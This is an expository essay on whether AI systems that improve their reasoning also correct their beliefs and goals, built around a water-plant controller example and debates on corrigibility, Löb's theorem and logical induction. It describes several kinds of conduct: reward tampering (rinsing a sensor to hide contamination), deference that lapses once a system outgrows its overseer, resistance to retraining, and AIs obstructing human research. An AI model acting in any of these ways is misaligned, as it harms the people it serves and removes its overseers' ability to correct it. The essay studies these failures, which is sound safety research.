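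In both cases, thousands of people worked on the problem and checked one another. Taylor herself emphasised that dealing with chlorofluorocarbons took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime, and she described history as a process of summarizing data, building models and communicating across time. The human record is therefore mostly evidence about communities with instruments, journals and rivals, whereas a single controller has no rivals to find its mistakes.

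Kosoy replied that she used "learning" to mean only that the agent doesn't know its environment at the start. She assumed nothing about how the agent works inside, so a chemist who reasons from first principles also counts as a learner, and the impossibility results apply to the chemist too. She can't work out by thought alone which of the two buttons leads to Heaven. Taylor agreed that some assumption about the environment is necessary and suggested that it should resemble the symmetry of physical laws across space and time, which lets chemistry learned in one place work in another.

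Kosoy proposed a related mathematical idea, that the world may contain many analytic functions. These are functions so smooth that their values on any small interval determine their values everywhere. If the plant responded to doses in this way, knowing exactly how it responds to small doses would be enough to determine how it responds to large ones. A rule with an "if" in it, such as "if the dose exceeds five units, the filters clog", is not analytic, and no amount of data from doses below five will reveal it.

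Extrapolation is fragile even without hidden rules of this kind. Suppose the response to a dose follows a cubic curve, which four exact points determine. Engineers measure the response at doses of 0, 1, 2 and 3. If each measurement may be off by up to 1 unit, the prediction for a dose of 6 may be off by up to 111 units. People can reason far beyond their data, but only if they know the form of the law and have measured accurately.

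Kosoy's agenda partly concedes Taylor's complaint about what learning theory can prove. It notes that most known regret bounds have a "trial and error" form, in which the agent must go through many full cycles of action and response before the bound becomes informative. Kosoy found this unsatisfactory because an agent with a model should be able to extrapolate before completing even one cycle. She hoped to get better bounds from the way the world separates into levels, with slow processes above fast ones and large structures above small ones. People understood the flow of rivers, for example, long before they understood atoms. Proving such a bound would bring part of what Taylor calls thinking into learning theory, but in 2018 this was only a hope.

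### Entropy before anyone had the concept

Correcting a faulty world model sometimes requires a concept that nobody has yet. In 2021, Byrnes and Kosoy debated how a learning system could find one. Kosoy had proposed a formal standard for a safe and capable AI, and Byrnes asked what kind of algorithm could meet it.

His example was informational entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of how unpredictable a message is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while the toss of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has only about 0.08 bits. The concept helps to predict things such as how far a file will compress, but it isn't obvious. Byrnes imagined an AI in a world where humans had never invented it, and saw three possibilities:

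- The AI never acquires the concept or anything equivalent, so it makes worse predictions about subjects such as communication protocols.
- Its prior already covers every way of conceptualizing the world, and data slowly eliminate all but the useful ones.
- It builds its model actively. It notices odd patterns, directs its attention to them, tries out ideas, and after some trial and error invents entropy. It then uses the new concept to find others.

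Byrnes expected only active model-building to reach human-level ability in practice, and he thought it far more dangerous than elimination because it involves planning. If he is right, the self-correction argument relies on the same ability that makes a system hard to control.

Kosoy thought the objection confused an algorithm with a standard that an algorithm might meet. She agreed that a powerful AI needs a very rich set of hypotheses, but said it doesn't have to store them as a list and cross them off. It might reach the right one by adding detail gradually. For example, if a description consists of answers to twenty yes-or-no questions, there are over a million possible descriptions, but a learner that can settle each question separately needs only twenty decisions. Otherwise, it may have to search through all the descriptions.

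Byrnes accepted the distinction but was not reassured by it. He argued that the best algorithms for adding detail may be ones that, loosely speaking, try to understand things, and that by default such algorithms would also seize control of their off-switches. He also put a lot of weight on the possibility that no learning algorithm with strong guarantees exists at human level. He could picture a regret bound for an agent choosing among slot machines, but found it hard to picture one for an agent that must discover concepts when nobody knows in advance what they look like, how many there are, how hard they are to find or how well they will generalize.

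Kosoy answered that people can prove a theorem about every x without imagining every x. The programmers of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, could not have foreseen all the strategies it found, and they didn't need to. As for existence, she took human brains and deep learning as evidence that powerful learning algorithms are possible. No algorithm can learn every world, so these algorithms must suit some particular set of worlds. Because they are so general, that set probably has a simple description. Researchers would then need to find that description and prove bounds for it.

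Kosoy's point about theorems is correct. The bound for a finite hypothesis class, for example, covers hypotheses nobody has examined. AlphaGo is a less helpful example because its programmers had the exact rules of Go and because, as Byrnes pointed out, nobody has a performance guarantee for AlphaGo or for the brain. Kosoy replied that research consists of getting things we don't yet have. She conceded that a literal guarantee for the brain would be very hard to prove, since the brain may not be a clean implementation of any algorithm.

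The inference from brains to a simple description is more doubtful. Any working algorithm suits the set of worlds where it works, so the claim has content only if that set has a simple description. In 2018 Kosoy had argued that a collection of unrelated tricks evolved for prehistoric problems would not explain the moon landing. A commenter suggested an intermediate view, in which intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little with a fairly broad range of tasks, and compared it to the human body, which has many useful features but no simple core. Kosoy answered that the body does have a core, roughly a spine, jointed limbs and fingers, and that the other features mostly add efficiency.

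If the commenter is right, brains could work as well as they do even though the worlds that suit them have no short description. The question is still open for artificial networks too. AISI's research agenda includes how training and a learner's built-in preferences shape generalization.

### Which proof would come first

Byrnes then reconstructed the argument he thought Kosoy had in mind. In it, researchers find an algorithm with a proved regret bound. Seizing the off-switch would score so badly on the objective that it would break the bound, so the algorithm won't do it.

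Instead, he expected that either nobody would ever prove such a bound for a human-level learner, or the proof would cover only algorithms packed with features designed for alignment and would contain a long section headed "Lemma 1: This learning algorithm will be aligned". He reasoned that a system that pursues goals probably won't do well on an objective unless it is trying to. Proving Lemma 1 would solve the alignment problem, and the performance bound would add little.

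This looked circular to Kosoy, because she couldn't see what Lemma 1 could be other than some kind of performance guarantee. Byrnes proposed a definition of alignment for an algorithm that learns a world model, marks certain things in it as goals, and plans to bring them about. Such an algorithm is aligned if the things it marks match the objective as closely as anything in the model could, and if this stays true as the model improves. He admitted that the definition would be difficult to make rigorous and might turn out to be equivalent to a claim about long-run performance. He still expected the proof to establish alignment first and derive performance from it, because he thought that only specific design features could solve the alignment problem and that researchers would have to reason about those features directly.

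Kosoy doubted that such a lemma was necessary. She described a world with levels, in which keeping a fast process in a certain pattern works as a single action on a slower one. At the plant, dozens of small doses keep the chlorine steady, and a manager planning the month can treat "keep it steady at this level" as one choice. An algorithm that plans efficiently in such a world would form intermediate goals as part of planning, without needing a separate proof that it had picked the right ones. She thought efficient planning should be possible under some assumptions and hoped efficient learning was too.

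Kosoy and Byrnes also disagreed about how to divide the work. Kosoy wanted to define a safe standard first and regarded finding an algorithm that meets it as a largely separate problem, one that also interests researchers outside AI safety. Byrnes thought this division would leave most of the danger in the second problem. He argued that if someone built a safe model-builder with human-level abilities, people could run it, switch it off, and read new concepts out of its model, including ones useful for safety research. Kosoy did not rule this out, but she wasn't sure people could read the model of a superhuman system.

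Neither of them persuaded the other, but Byrnes's definition shows a drawback of repairing concepts. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, he lists "ontological crises" among the problems that need their own solutions. These occur when an agent's concepts change so much that it is no longer clear what its old goals refer to. Kosoy dislikes the name but agrees that researchers need to understand how an agent can have goals that depend on things it can't observe. Solvent in the plant's water is one such thing. The argument about world models does not settle whether better reasoning repairs goals as well as beliefs.

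### Repairs that make things worse

A system that can form the right concept may still choose the wrong one. Suppose the controller starts with the earlier weights of 0.90 for a storm, 0.09 for a faulty sensor and 0.01 for a spill, and that chlorine fails to recover with a probability of 5 per cent in a storm and 90 per cent in either of the other cases. After one such failure, the weights become about 33 per cent for a storm, 60 per cent for a faulty sensor and 7 per cent for a spill. If the true cause is a spill, the controller has correctly detected that something is wrong, but the explanation it now considers most likely, a faulty sensor, is false. If it adopts that explanation, it will ignore the one reading that could have revealed the spill.

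A controller that keeps all three explanations and weighs the losses would do better. Given the earlier losses, it should shut the intake once the probability of a spill passes 5 per cent, so it should act at the current 7 per cent. A second chlorine meter would also help. If the two meters would agree 99 per cent of the time with a working sensor but only 1 per cent of the time with a faulty one, their agreement raises the probability of a spill to 16 per cent. Whether a revision is an improvement therefore depends on the system's method and on whether a cheap test is available at the plant.

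Improving the model more often than not is also not enough, because a single bad revision can stop all later ones. Suppose 60 per cent of revisions improve the model, the rest damage it, and all are the same size. After 100 independent revisions, there is only about a 2 per cent chance that the damaging ones outnumber the improvements. But revisions are not all the same size. If one in fifty disables the system's ability to notice further errors, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 will do so.

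Training a neural network on new cases can make it lose what it learned from old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, so a controller retrained on solvent might get worse at handling storms. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this "totally curable" and proposes a modified training algorithm. He and his colleague Khurram Javed also defend a "big world hypothesis", that the world is massively more complex than any agent, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. Their claim is about learning, not safety, but it supports the idea that no fixed model will stay good enough. It also means that the model will always need further revision, and each revision could do damage.

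### Whether the correction comes in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, raised doubts about whether better prediction would correct a system in time with a colleague who hoped to reduce most alignment problems to ordinary learning problems. He imagined simple learning systems behaving badly and the colleague saying that enough predictive power would fix it. Yudkowsky replied that even if that were right, he wasn't sure the fix would come before the world ended.

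A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what his worry depends on. At each step a system finds its error with probability d. If it doesn't, the error does irreversible harm with probability h, and otherwise the system goes on to the next step. Let P be the probability that it corrects the error in time. Then

P = d + (1 − d)(1 − h)P

and solving for P gives

P = d / (d + (1 − d)h)

| d | h | Corrected in time |
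|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 91% |

When both probabilities are small, the result depends almost entirely on their ratio, so a system that thinks and acts twice as fast gains almost nothing. With h at 0.01, the system must find 91 per cent of its errors at the first step to have a 99.9 per cent chance of correcting a given error in time. The risk also accumulates across errors. If the system has about a 92 per cent chance of correcting each error in time, its chance of surviving ten independent errors is only about 42 per cent.

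*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a reason to expect d and h to rise together. It predicts that the inner workings of AI systems will turn out to be an incredible mess, and that the reasoning that untangles the mess enough to aim a system will also make the system more capable. A more capable system can usually do more harm when it is wrong. In the table, the chance of timely correction falls slightly when d rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and h rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

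The formula also assumes that every error is equally easy to find, so it overestimates the chance of timely correction. Suppose half of all errors have a d of 0.2 and the system cannot detect the other half, as with the solvent that doesn't react with chlorine. The average d is still 0.1, but with h at 0.01 the chance of timely correction falls from 92 to 48 per cent, and better reasoning about the detectable errors cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

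Physical delay helps more. If the controller can still flush the two-hour holding tank, it has twelve decisions in which to find the error before the town drinks the water. With d at 0.1, it has a 72 per cent chance of doing so. The tank raises the overall chance of a timely correction from 92 to 98 per cent when h is 0.01, and from 53 to 87 per cent when h is 0.1. This delay requires no intelligence, but it does not help with an error the controller would never find.

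One idea in Kosoy's 2018 agenda effectively assumes that correction will come in time. An agent might learn the general features of its world safely, and those features might let it predict every trap in the details it learns later. Chemistry fits this fairly well, because a chemist can learn that solvents are poisonous without poisoning a town. But like her assumption about successive learners, this may amount to little more than assuming that the world is learnable.

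### What the argument assumes about the world

Self-correction needs assumptions about the world, as statistical guarantees do, so that need is not by itself a reason to rely on self-correction instead. A system's errors must have effects it can observe, or it must have enough related facts to infer its blind spots. The laws that hold where it has experience must also hold where it has none. It must have access to tests that distinguish a true repair from a plausible false one, and enough resources to run them. Dangers must also have early enough signs, or cause damage slowly enough, for the system to find them in time.

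The argument also depends on realizability, because any description a system could build from concepts it invents already belongs to its hypothesis class. The ability to invent concepts such as entropy makes that class larger than anyone could list, which is an advantage over choosing among a few fixed hypotheses. But the class must still contain an adequate description, and the system must find it before the harm is done. No-free-lunch reasoning applies to a method of inventing concepts as much as to any other way of learning.

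Operators can make some of these assumptions true in a particular place. At the plant, they can install a solvent sensor, a second chlorine meter and a holding tank, each of which makes it more likely that good reasoning by the controller will be enough. Nobody can do the same for every environment where a general-purpose system might act.

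## Whether self-improvement also corrects goals

A controller can use a solvent sensor to correct its beliefs about the water, but not to correct its goal. Suppose the plant's designers install such a sensor and train the controller with a reward that rises as the reading falls. In training, the only way to keep the reading low is to keep solvent out of the water, so a controller that aims at clean water and one that aims at low readings act alike. Later the operators give the controller a valve that rinses dirt off the sensor with clean water. When the tanker overturns, a controller that aims at low readings rinses the sensor and leaves the intake open.

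### A wrong goal need not cause a wrong prediction

This controller has made no mistake about the world. It correctly predicted that rinsing would lower the reading, and it may also have predicted that people in the town would fall ill. A false belief usually makes a system worse at achieving its goal, whatever that goal is. For example, a controller that is wrong about how fast a valve closes will do worse both at keeping the water clean and at keeping the reading low, so it has a reason to correct the belief. The goal of low readings does great harm to the town, but it doesn't worsen the controller's performance by the controller's own standard. A better world model would only help the controller find the rinsing trick sooner.

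More training data can make this worse. In the comments on *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski explains that when a system learns a model of where its reward comes from, the model that fits the data best traces the reward to the physical device that delivers it, while a model that traces it to people's values may predict less well. Suppose that on five days in training a faulty sensor gave a high reading for clean water, so the controller got a low reward. If the hypothesis that reward depends on the water gave each of those low rewards a probability of 1 per cent, and the hypothesis that reward depends on the reading predicted them almost with certainty, the five days would multiply the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by about 10^10.

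The contrast between beliefs and goals does not hold for a controller whose goal is to achieve whatever its operators want. A mistake about what they want is a false belief, so the controller has a reason to correct it.

### Starting points from which errors shrink

Christiano builds on this idea in *Corrigibility* (2017). Alignment researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, for instance by letting its operators switch it off. Christiano uses the word more broadly, for a system that helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix their mistakes, stay informed about its behaviour and keep control of their resources. He argues that a sufficiently corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible. This would create a broad "basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which the system moves towards acceptable behaviour.

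For this to work, all of the following must be true:

1. The system acts on its overseer's short-term preferences as it understands them, including her preferences about how it responds to correction.
2. Even a rough model of the overseer is enough to predict that she wants the system to stop when she presses the off button, and that she doesn't want it to lie to her.
3. The system can also tell that she would like it to understand her better.
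4. When it changes itself or builds a successor, it tries to serve her actual preferences, and does not try to preserve its current approximation of them.
5. No single change is large enough to make any of this false.

An agent with a fixed goal would normally protect that goal from modification and pass it on to its successors, along with any distortion in it. Christiano argues that an agent that cooperates only because it shares the overseer's long-term values is also fragile, because a slight difference in values makes the two adversaries. He compares such designs to walking on a balance beam, and a corrigible system to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

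A simple model shows how the ravine limits error. Suppose each round of self-improvement removes a fifth of the existing error in the system's grasp of what its overseer wants, but adds a new error of up to 0.1. If the system starts with no error, the total never exceeds 0.5, however many rounds there are. Without this correction, the total could reach 1 after ten rounds. So if the system stays corrigible as long as its error is below 1, the correction keeps it corrigible indefinitely. But if each round also carries a 1 per cent chance of a jump out of the ravine, to where errors are no longer corrected, the system has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 rounds.

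Christiano acknowledges that some small changes to a mind would cause such a jump, and says that designers must build systems whose likely successors stay in the ravine. He also grants that a system that learns corrigibility from data may behave corrigibly on familiar inputs and fail on others. Corrigibility therefore can't be the only protection against that kind of failure. He thought the most plausible remedy was adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the system misbehave and train it on them.

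The basin also doesn't correct a system that starts outside it. The controller that aims at low readings behaved perfectly in training, but it doesn't try to learn what the operators want. Replacing the sensor with a record of the operators' approval could leave the same problem, because a controller might learn to aim at the record. To avoid this, Christiano proposes that the system predict how the overseer would respond if asked about an action beforehand. Anyone asked "How happy would you be if I rinsed the sensor to hide the solvent?" would object, and a system could predict this without a subtle theory of human values.

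That works well for blatant cases, but *The limits of corrigibility*, a reply to Christiano, argues that outside a few simple examples, a strongly corrigible system would still have to work out what people value, especially when its decisions are powerful and have long-term effects. For instance, a controller choosing which of a thousand facts to put in a one-page briefing will influence the operators' decision whatever it includes. To tell legitimate influence from manipulation, it needs some idea of what the operators care about.

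### Yudkowsky on the first step and on deference

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's first step was already dangerous. In a 2018 discussion of Christiano's agenda, he pointed out that the process has to begin with a system that can build more capable successors without losing its corrigibility. He doubted that a person of average intelligence could design a much more intelligent and trustworthy person, even in a thousand years, so the first system would have to be very capable. It would also come from ordinary training, which he expected to produce something that mostly does what its makers rewarded but has odd exceptions. A system that searches hard for good plans creates unusual situations, where those exceptions are likely to appear.

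Christiano replied that training doesn't have to reproduce the intended behaviour exactly, as long as the system meets something like his control guarantee and never fails catastrophically. Developers can also keep training it on the unusual situations it creates. He conceded that this leaves a harder problem, in which the system's rare failure is to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it. But he expected researchers to first do many experiments on smaller systems, where failure is not a disaster. He thought there was a more than one in three chance that alignment methods will scale up with AI without much extra work each time, and took Yudkowsky to be over 90 per cent confident that they won't.

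Yudkowsky's other main objection was that deference conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. He compared it to a belief that 51 is a prime number (it is 3 times 17). He thought a superintelligent system could hold this belief permanently and reason well about everything else, but that training on examples labelled by people would be very unlikely to produce such a system, because ordinary reasoning keeps contradicting the belief. Similarly, he could imagine a person of average intelligence who had learned to defer to aliens that eat babies, but he didn't expect her to keep deferring if she became far more intelligent and worked out what her own ways of thinking implied.

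Christiano's 2017 post had already answered part of this. In his design, the system switches off because the overseer prefers it to, so its deference doesn't depend on a delicate balance of incentives that a cleverer system could upset. He expected deference to shape how the system reasons, because people would supervise the steps of its reasoning, rather than to be a rule the system could examine and reject. Yudkowsky doubted that this supervision would work, because people can't put into words much of what makes them intelligent.

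The comparison with 51 is weaker than it looks, because arithmetic contradicts the belief whatever the system wants, but no fact contradicts the goal of doing what an overseer prefers. Another goal can conflict with it, though. If training has produced a controller that mostly defers to its operators but also cares about low readings, deferring will sometimes mean accepting a higher reading, and a more intelligent controller will notice more of these conflicts. The strength of Yudkowsky's objection therefore depends on whether training leaves such goals behind, and good behaviour in training doesn't show whether it has.

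### Learning to revise the standard itself

Christiano's argument takes the overseer's preferences as the standard, but overseers make mistakes. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski asks how a system could learn correct behaviour when no source of instruction is completely reliable. His main example is language. Children hear speech full of errors, their parents can't state all the rules of grammar, and dictionaries contain misprints. Nearly everyone still learns to speak correctly, and some learn to speak better than their teachers.

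Machine learning usually needs a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each output is. Demski argues that people can't write down a perfect one for human values. Designers could instead have the system learn the values, but then they need a rule for learning them, and that rule may be wrong. If the system learns that rule as well, they need another rule for learning rules. Each step helps but leaves a new standard unspecified. Demski therefore wants a single learner that can accept correction at every level. Because people can comment on only a few levels, the learner should also apply what it learns at one level to the others.

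Such a system would also accept feedback on how it reached an answer. At the plant, an operator could tell the controller that getting a low reading was the wrong kind of reason to rinse the sensor, even when the water was clean and the result did no harm. Rewarding only results could never teach this. The system would also need to be able to reinterpret old feedback, for instance if it learned that an operator gives careless answers just before lunch. If it invents new concepts, as Byrnes expects capable systems to do, it should still follow the intent of corrections that people phrased in the old ones.

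Demski explains in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that a supervisor, a second component that learns which ways of thinking are bad and removes them, is just as likely to be faulty as the rest of the system but is exempt from correction. He wants every part of the system that can adapt to be open to feedback. This is hard to do in a Bayesian framework because hypotheses would have to include evaluations of one another and of themselves, so the system's trust in a hypothesis could depend on that hypothesis's evaluation of itself. Demski notes that standard Bayesian theory bounds errors in predicting observations but provides no such bound for feedback about the hypotheses.

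His first attempt at a formal version uses quantilizers. A quantilizer starts with a source of fairly safe actions, such as the doses that human operators would choose, ranks them by an estimated value, and picks at random from the top fraction q. If the original source leads to catastrophe with probability c, the quantilizer does so with a probability of at most

c/q

because picking from the top fraction q can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely. With c at one in a million and q at 1 per cent, the limit is one in 10,000. Demski's construction also lets quantilizers choose the value estimates, the safe sources and the fractions that other quantilizers use, and looks for a distribution of all these that reproduces itself when the process runs again.

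At such a fixed point, further revision changes nothing, but the result may still be bad. The rule "prefer whatever lowers the reading" can meet its own standard just as consistently as "prefer whatever keeps the water clean". Demski also found a worse problem. If most of the starting components are malign, they can choose innocent-looking successors that contain subtle faults, and then disappear. Anyone inspecting the final system would find no malign components to correct.

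The system therefore needs more than consistency to keep its revisions from drifting. Demski says it must start in a benign state, so that it interprets people's first simple corrections roughly as they meant them. It also needs people to keep supplying corrections, which play the role of the one-fifth reduction in the ravine model, and those people need tools that show them how it thinks. It must not edit away its ability to make further good revisions, a danger that a commenter raised. A more recent proposal, *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), would judge the reasoning itself by its legitimacy, a notion meant to extend ideas such as logical validity. This might rule out value changes caused by deception, but nobody has defined legitimacy precisely enough to build it into a learner.

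### Why a capable system might refuse to improve itself

Self-improvement also puts the system's current goals at risk. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a capable AI would have much the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a capable AI. He is responding to the classic argument that an AI with nearly any goal has a reason to improve itself, because greater ability would help it achieve that goal.

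His example is an AI that makes paper clips. If it builds a successor and rewards it only for the clips the successor makes, it has created a rival for the same metal. The problem remains if both are judged by one shared measure of success, because training may not give a system the goal being measured. The first AI might have learned to value bending metal into clips, while the second might discover that casting them is faster and learn to value casting. Casting would count as an improvement on the shared measure, but the first AI would think its metal was being misused.

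Researchers have observed such errors in small systems. Salib describes an agent rewarded in training for opening chests with keys, in an environment where keys were always scarce. When its designers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. He adds that learning where a goal came from doesn't change the goal. People now know that natural selection favoured the desire for food and sex because it spread genes, but few would agree to starve in exchange for more fertile descendants.

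Salib thinks that whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to recognize this risk, improve itself, and make a successor keep its goals. He thinks recognizing the risk is the easiest of the three and preserving goals is the hardest, so he predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People could still continue improving AI without its help. His argument also doesn't cover AI tools that help people build better AI but have no model of their own goals.

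The conclusion depends on what the AI stands to lose. Suppose the controller expects 1 unit of whatever it values if it stays as it is, 2 units from a successor that shares its goal and nothing from one that doesn't. It should improve itself only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the goal will survive. But if there is already a 90 per cent chance that the operators will replace it with a system that has a different goal, it can expect only 0.1 units from staying as it is, so it should improve itself if it is more than 5 per cent sure. Salib recognizes that people tend to stop running obsolete models, but he treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, when it could equally be a reason for them to risk improving themselves.

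Salib's argument poses a problem for any plan that relies on self-improvement. If a system can preserve its goals, it will pass on the unintended ones too. If it can't but improves itself anyway, its successors may have goals that nobody chose. Neither outcome brings the goals closer to what people want, unless the system already aims at that or people correct it from outside. A controller that avoids self-improvement because its successor might have different goals also has reason to resist retraining by its operators, so its caution would be a form of resistance to correction.

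### Recent arguments that deference can last

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, proposes avoiding this conflict by giving a system no goal except corrigibility. He argues that earlier designs treated corrigibility as a limit on some other goal, such as making the world good, and that the other goal gave the system reasons to resist. Developers would reward behaviour such as a willingness to shut down or give up power, as Wiblin explains in his introduction to an interview with Harms recorded in October 2025. The proposal answers Yudkowsky's point about deference better than Christiano did, because it removes the competing goal. But it assumes that training can instil a single goal without leaving others behind, and Harms said that essentially nobody had tested the proposal.

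Jeremy Gillen, who has debated the proposal with Harms, gives the most detailed case against it in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They can fix every leak that appears on the lake and still know little about rust and large waves. The equivalent of the storm for AI is the situation where a system has learned a great deal on the job and has thought hard about its own motives. Training against bad behaviour makes that behaviour disappear, but it may remove only the evidence of a problem and leave the cause in place.

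Gillen gives the example of a system that consults its overseer only when it thinks she knows more than it does. Such a controller would ask the chemist about every odd reading while she knew more chemistry, and would stop once it knew more than she did. No test done before that point would reveal that it was going to stop. Suppose a system has 100 faults of this kind, and developers find and fix 60 of them through testing, after which more tests of the same sort find nothing. If each of the remaining 40 has an independent 5 per cent chance of mattering later, there is only a 13 per cent chance that none will. Gillen accepts that each repair helps a little, but thinks the benefit soon runs out.

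*why corrigibility matters if it matters at all* is more optimistic. It argues that Yudkowsky's problem of making a rational agent defer need not arise, because people learn to reason while others are correcting their behaviour, and AI systems could too. The essay points out that the complicated ways people defer to gods and ancestors all rest on a few simple mechanisms. As evidence that correction already works, it cites Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which xAI changed within a week after it began to promote Nazism in July 2025. The point about learning is good and fits Christiano's picture of deference as part of how a system reasons. The Grok case shows only that xAI could change the chatbot, since a system with no means of resisting would have been just as easy to correct whatever its disposition.

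David Dalrymple, who led the proposal for guaranteed safety, makes a bolder claim in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* He thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading language models came to understand what it means to be good, and no longer merely mirror human values. He says this fits better with his view before 2012, that a system superhuman in every kind of thinking would also be superhuman at morality, than with his later view that a system can be capable without being moral. If he is right, self-improvement could correct goals as well as beliefs, because a system that understood goodness better would also act better. However, understanding is much easier to observe than motive, and even the controller that rinses its sensor might be able to explain very well why towns need clean water.

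A commenter on Gillen's post raised a more modest hope, asking why a system that was beginning to doubt its deference could not report this while it was still inclined to help. He noted that people often give up a religion in stages and may suspect they will change their minds long before they do. Gillen agreed that such a period could give developers a chance, but he expected many changes to happen quickly once a system turned its attention to them. He also warned that a stage can look like a slow build-up that the person doesn't acknowledge, followed by a sudden change. Even with an early report, developers would have to find the cause of the doubt, and it would be much easier to train the system to stop reporting it.

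## Guarantees about the process of self-improvement

Developers can control how a system changes even if they can't be sure what goals its later versions will have. They can require every proposed change to pass a test, called an acceptance rule, before the system adopts it, and then try to prove a guarantee about the whole series of changes. The system still finds and repairs its own faults, but the proof bounds the damage a bad repair can do.

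### Rewriting only after a proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a very strict acceptance rule for a hypothetical program he named the Gödel machine. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and utility, which is the total reward it is designed to maximize. The machine replaces some of its code when it finds a proof that doing so now will yield more expected utility than keeping the code and continuing to search. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the proof search.

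The machine must prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, which is a demanding requirement. Suppose a new dosing rule would save the water plant 1 unit a day, but installing it would use up memory that a much better rule needs. The machine might find the better rule if it kept searching, so it can't prove that it should switch now. If the axioms are true, every rewrite it does make is better in expectation than continuing to search.

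The axioms can include probabilities, so chance events are no obstacle. According to *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the practical difficulty is obtaining an adequate model and a proof for changes to a complex learning system. To prove that one neural network will dose better than another, the plant's controller would need true axioms about the river, which brings back the assumption of realizability. The controller might also never find a proof, and would then keep its original code forever.

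### Why a reasoner can't simply trust its successor

Even with perfect axioms, a system that relies on proof has trouble approving a successor that relies on the same kind of proof. Suppose the controller must decide whether to install a faster version of itself that acts only after proving the action safe. The old controller can't foresee every action the new one will consider, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the new one proves safe is in fact safe.

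Let T be the proof system that both controllers use. T must be strong enough for arithmetic, which also lets it express statements about its own proofs. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. So the old controller can prove "if the successor proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that it can already prove safe, which it doesn't need a successor to check.

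The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

1. If T proved ψ, it would also prove □ψ, because it can check its own proofs. From ψ and □ψ it would get φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Together with □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ.
4. T can check that proof, so it proves □ψ, and step 2 then gives φ.

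The controller can't avoid this problem by adopting "whatever I prove is true" as an axiom. If φ is a contradiction, the axiom gives □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, the controller could then prove φ, and from that it could prove that anything is safe.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem for self-modifying agents in 2013. One way around it is to give the successor a weaker system. If T₁ consists of T₀ and an axiom that T₀ proves only truths, a controller using T₁ can trust a successor using T₀. A controller that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a hundred generations in this way, but each generation can prove less than the one before. The theorem also doesn't block some changes. For instance, the controller could prove that a faster program always gives the same doses as the old one without having to trust any future proof. The obstacle arises when the successor is supposed to reach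 conclusions that its predecessor hasn't.

### Beliefs that correct themselves in the limit

People trust their future judgment without a proof that it is sound, because they expect to know more later. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, including Taylor, models this kind of trust mathematically. The model covers beliefs about mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will do, and is based on a market.

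Each statement has a share that pays 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The share's price each day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement that day. A slow, reliable process publishes theorems over time. A trader is a strategy, computable in polynomial time, that buys and sells shares in response to prices. Its possible wealth on a given day is every total its holdings could be worth, consistent with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader exploits its prices.

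Suppose the reasoner keeps assigning 5 per cent probability to statements of the form "the 10ⁿ-th digit of π is 7". If these digits behave like random ones, a tenth of the statements are true, so a trader who buys at 0.05 gains 0.05 per share on average. With careful budgeting, this trader would exploit the market. A logical inductor's probabilities must therefore approach 10 per cent, even though the process that publishes theorems may take a very long time to settle each case.

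Garrabrant and colleagues derived a surprising number of properties from this single condition:

- **Coherence in the limit.** The probability of each statement converges, and the limits obey the laws of probability. Statements that the process proves go to 1, and those it refutes go to 0.
- **Calibration.** Among statements that the reasoner keeps giving a probability of about 80 per cent, about 80 per cent are true in the long run, provided that this share settles down.
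- **Self-trust.** If the reasoner supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 80 per cent, it gives the statement roughly that probability now, under the same supposition.

Logical induction is the best-known formal account of how a reasoner could repair its errors without knowing beforehand what they are. Any pattern in the errors that a fast program can find lets some trader profit, so the pattern can't last. The reasoner can trust itself without running into Löb's theorem because it has only high confidence in its later beliefs, not a proof that they are true.

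But the theorem gives no useful limit on how long this takes. The condition concerns only the long run, so the reasoner would still satisfy it if its prices on the first million days were replaced with nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that satisfies the condition, but it is far too slow for practical use.

A logical inductor also has beliefs but doesn't choose actions. A controller that used one to decide on doses would need a separate rule for acting, and a trader might never lose money on a wrong belief about an action the controller never takes. The guarantee doesn't help with the panel whose buttons lead to Heaven and Hell, because the agent has to choose before any evidence arrives. It also doesn't keep the controller from ruining the filters while its beliefs are still converging.

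### Sharing one risk among endless changes

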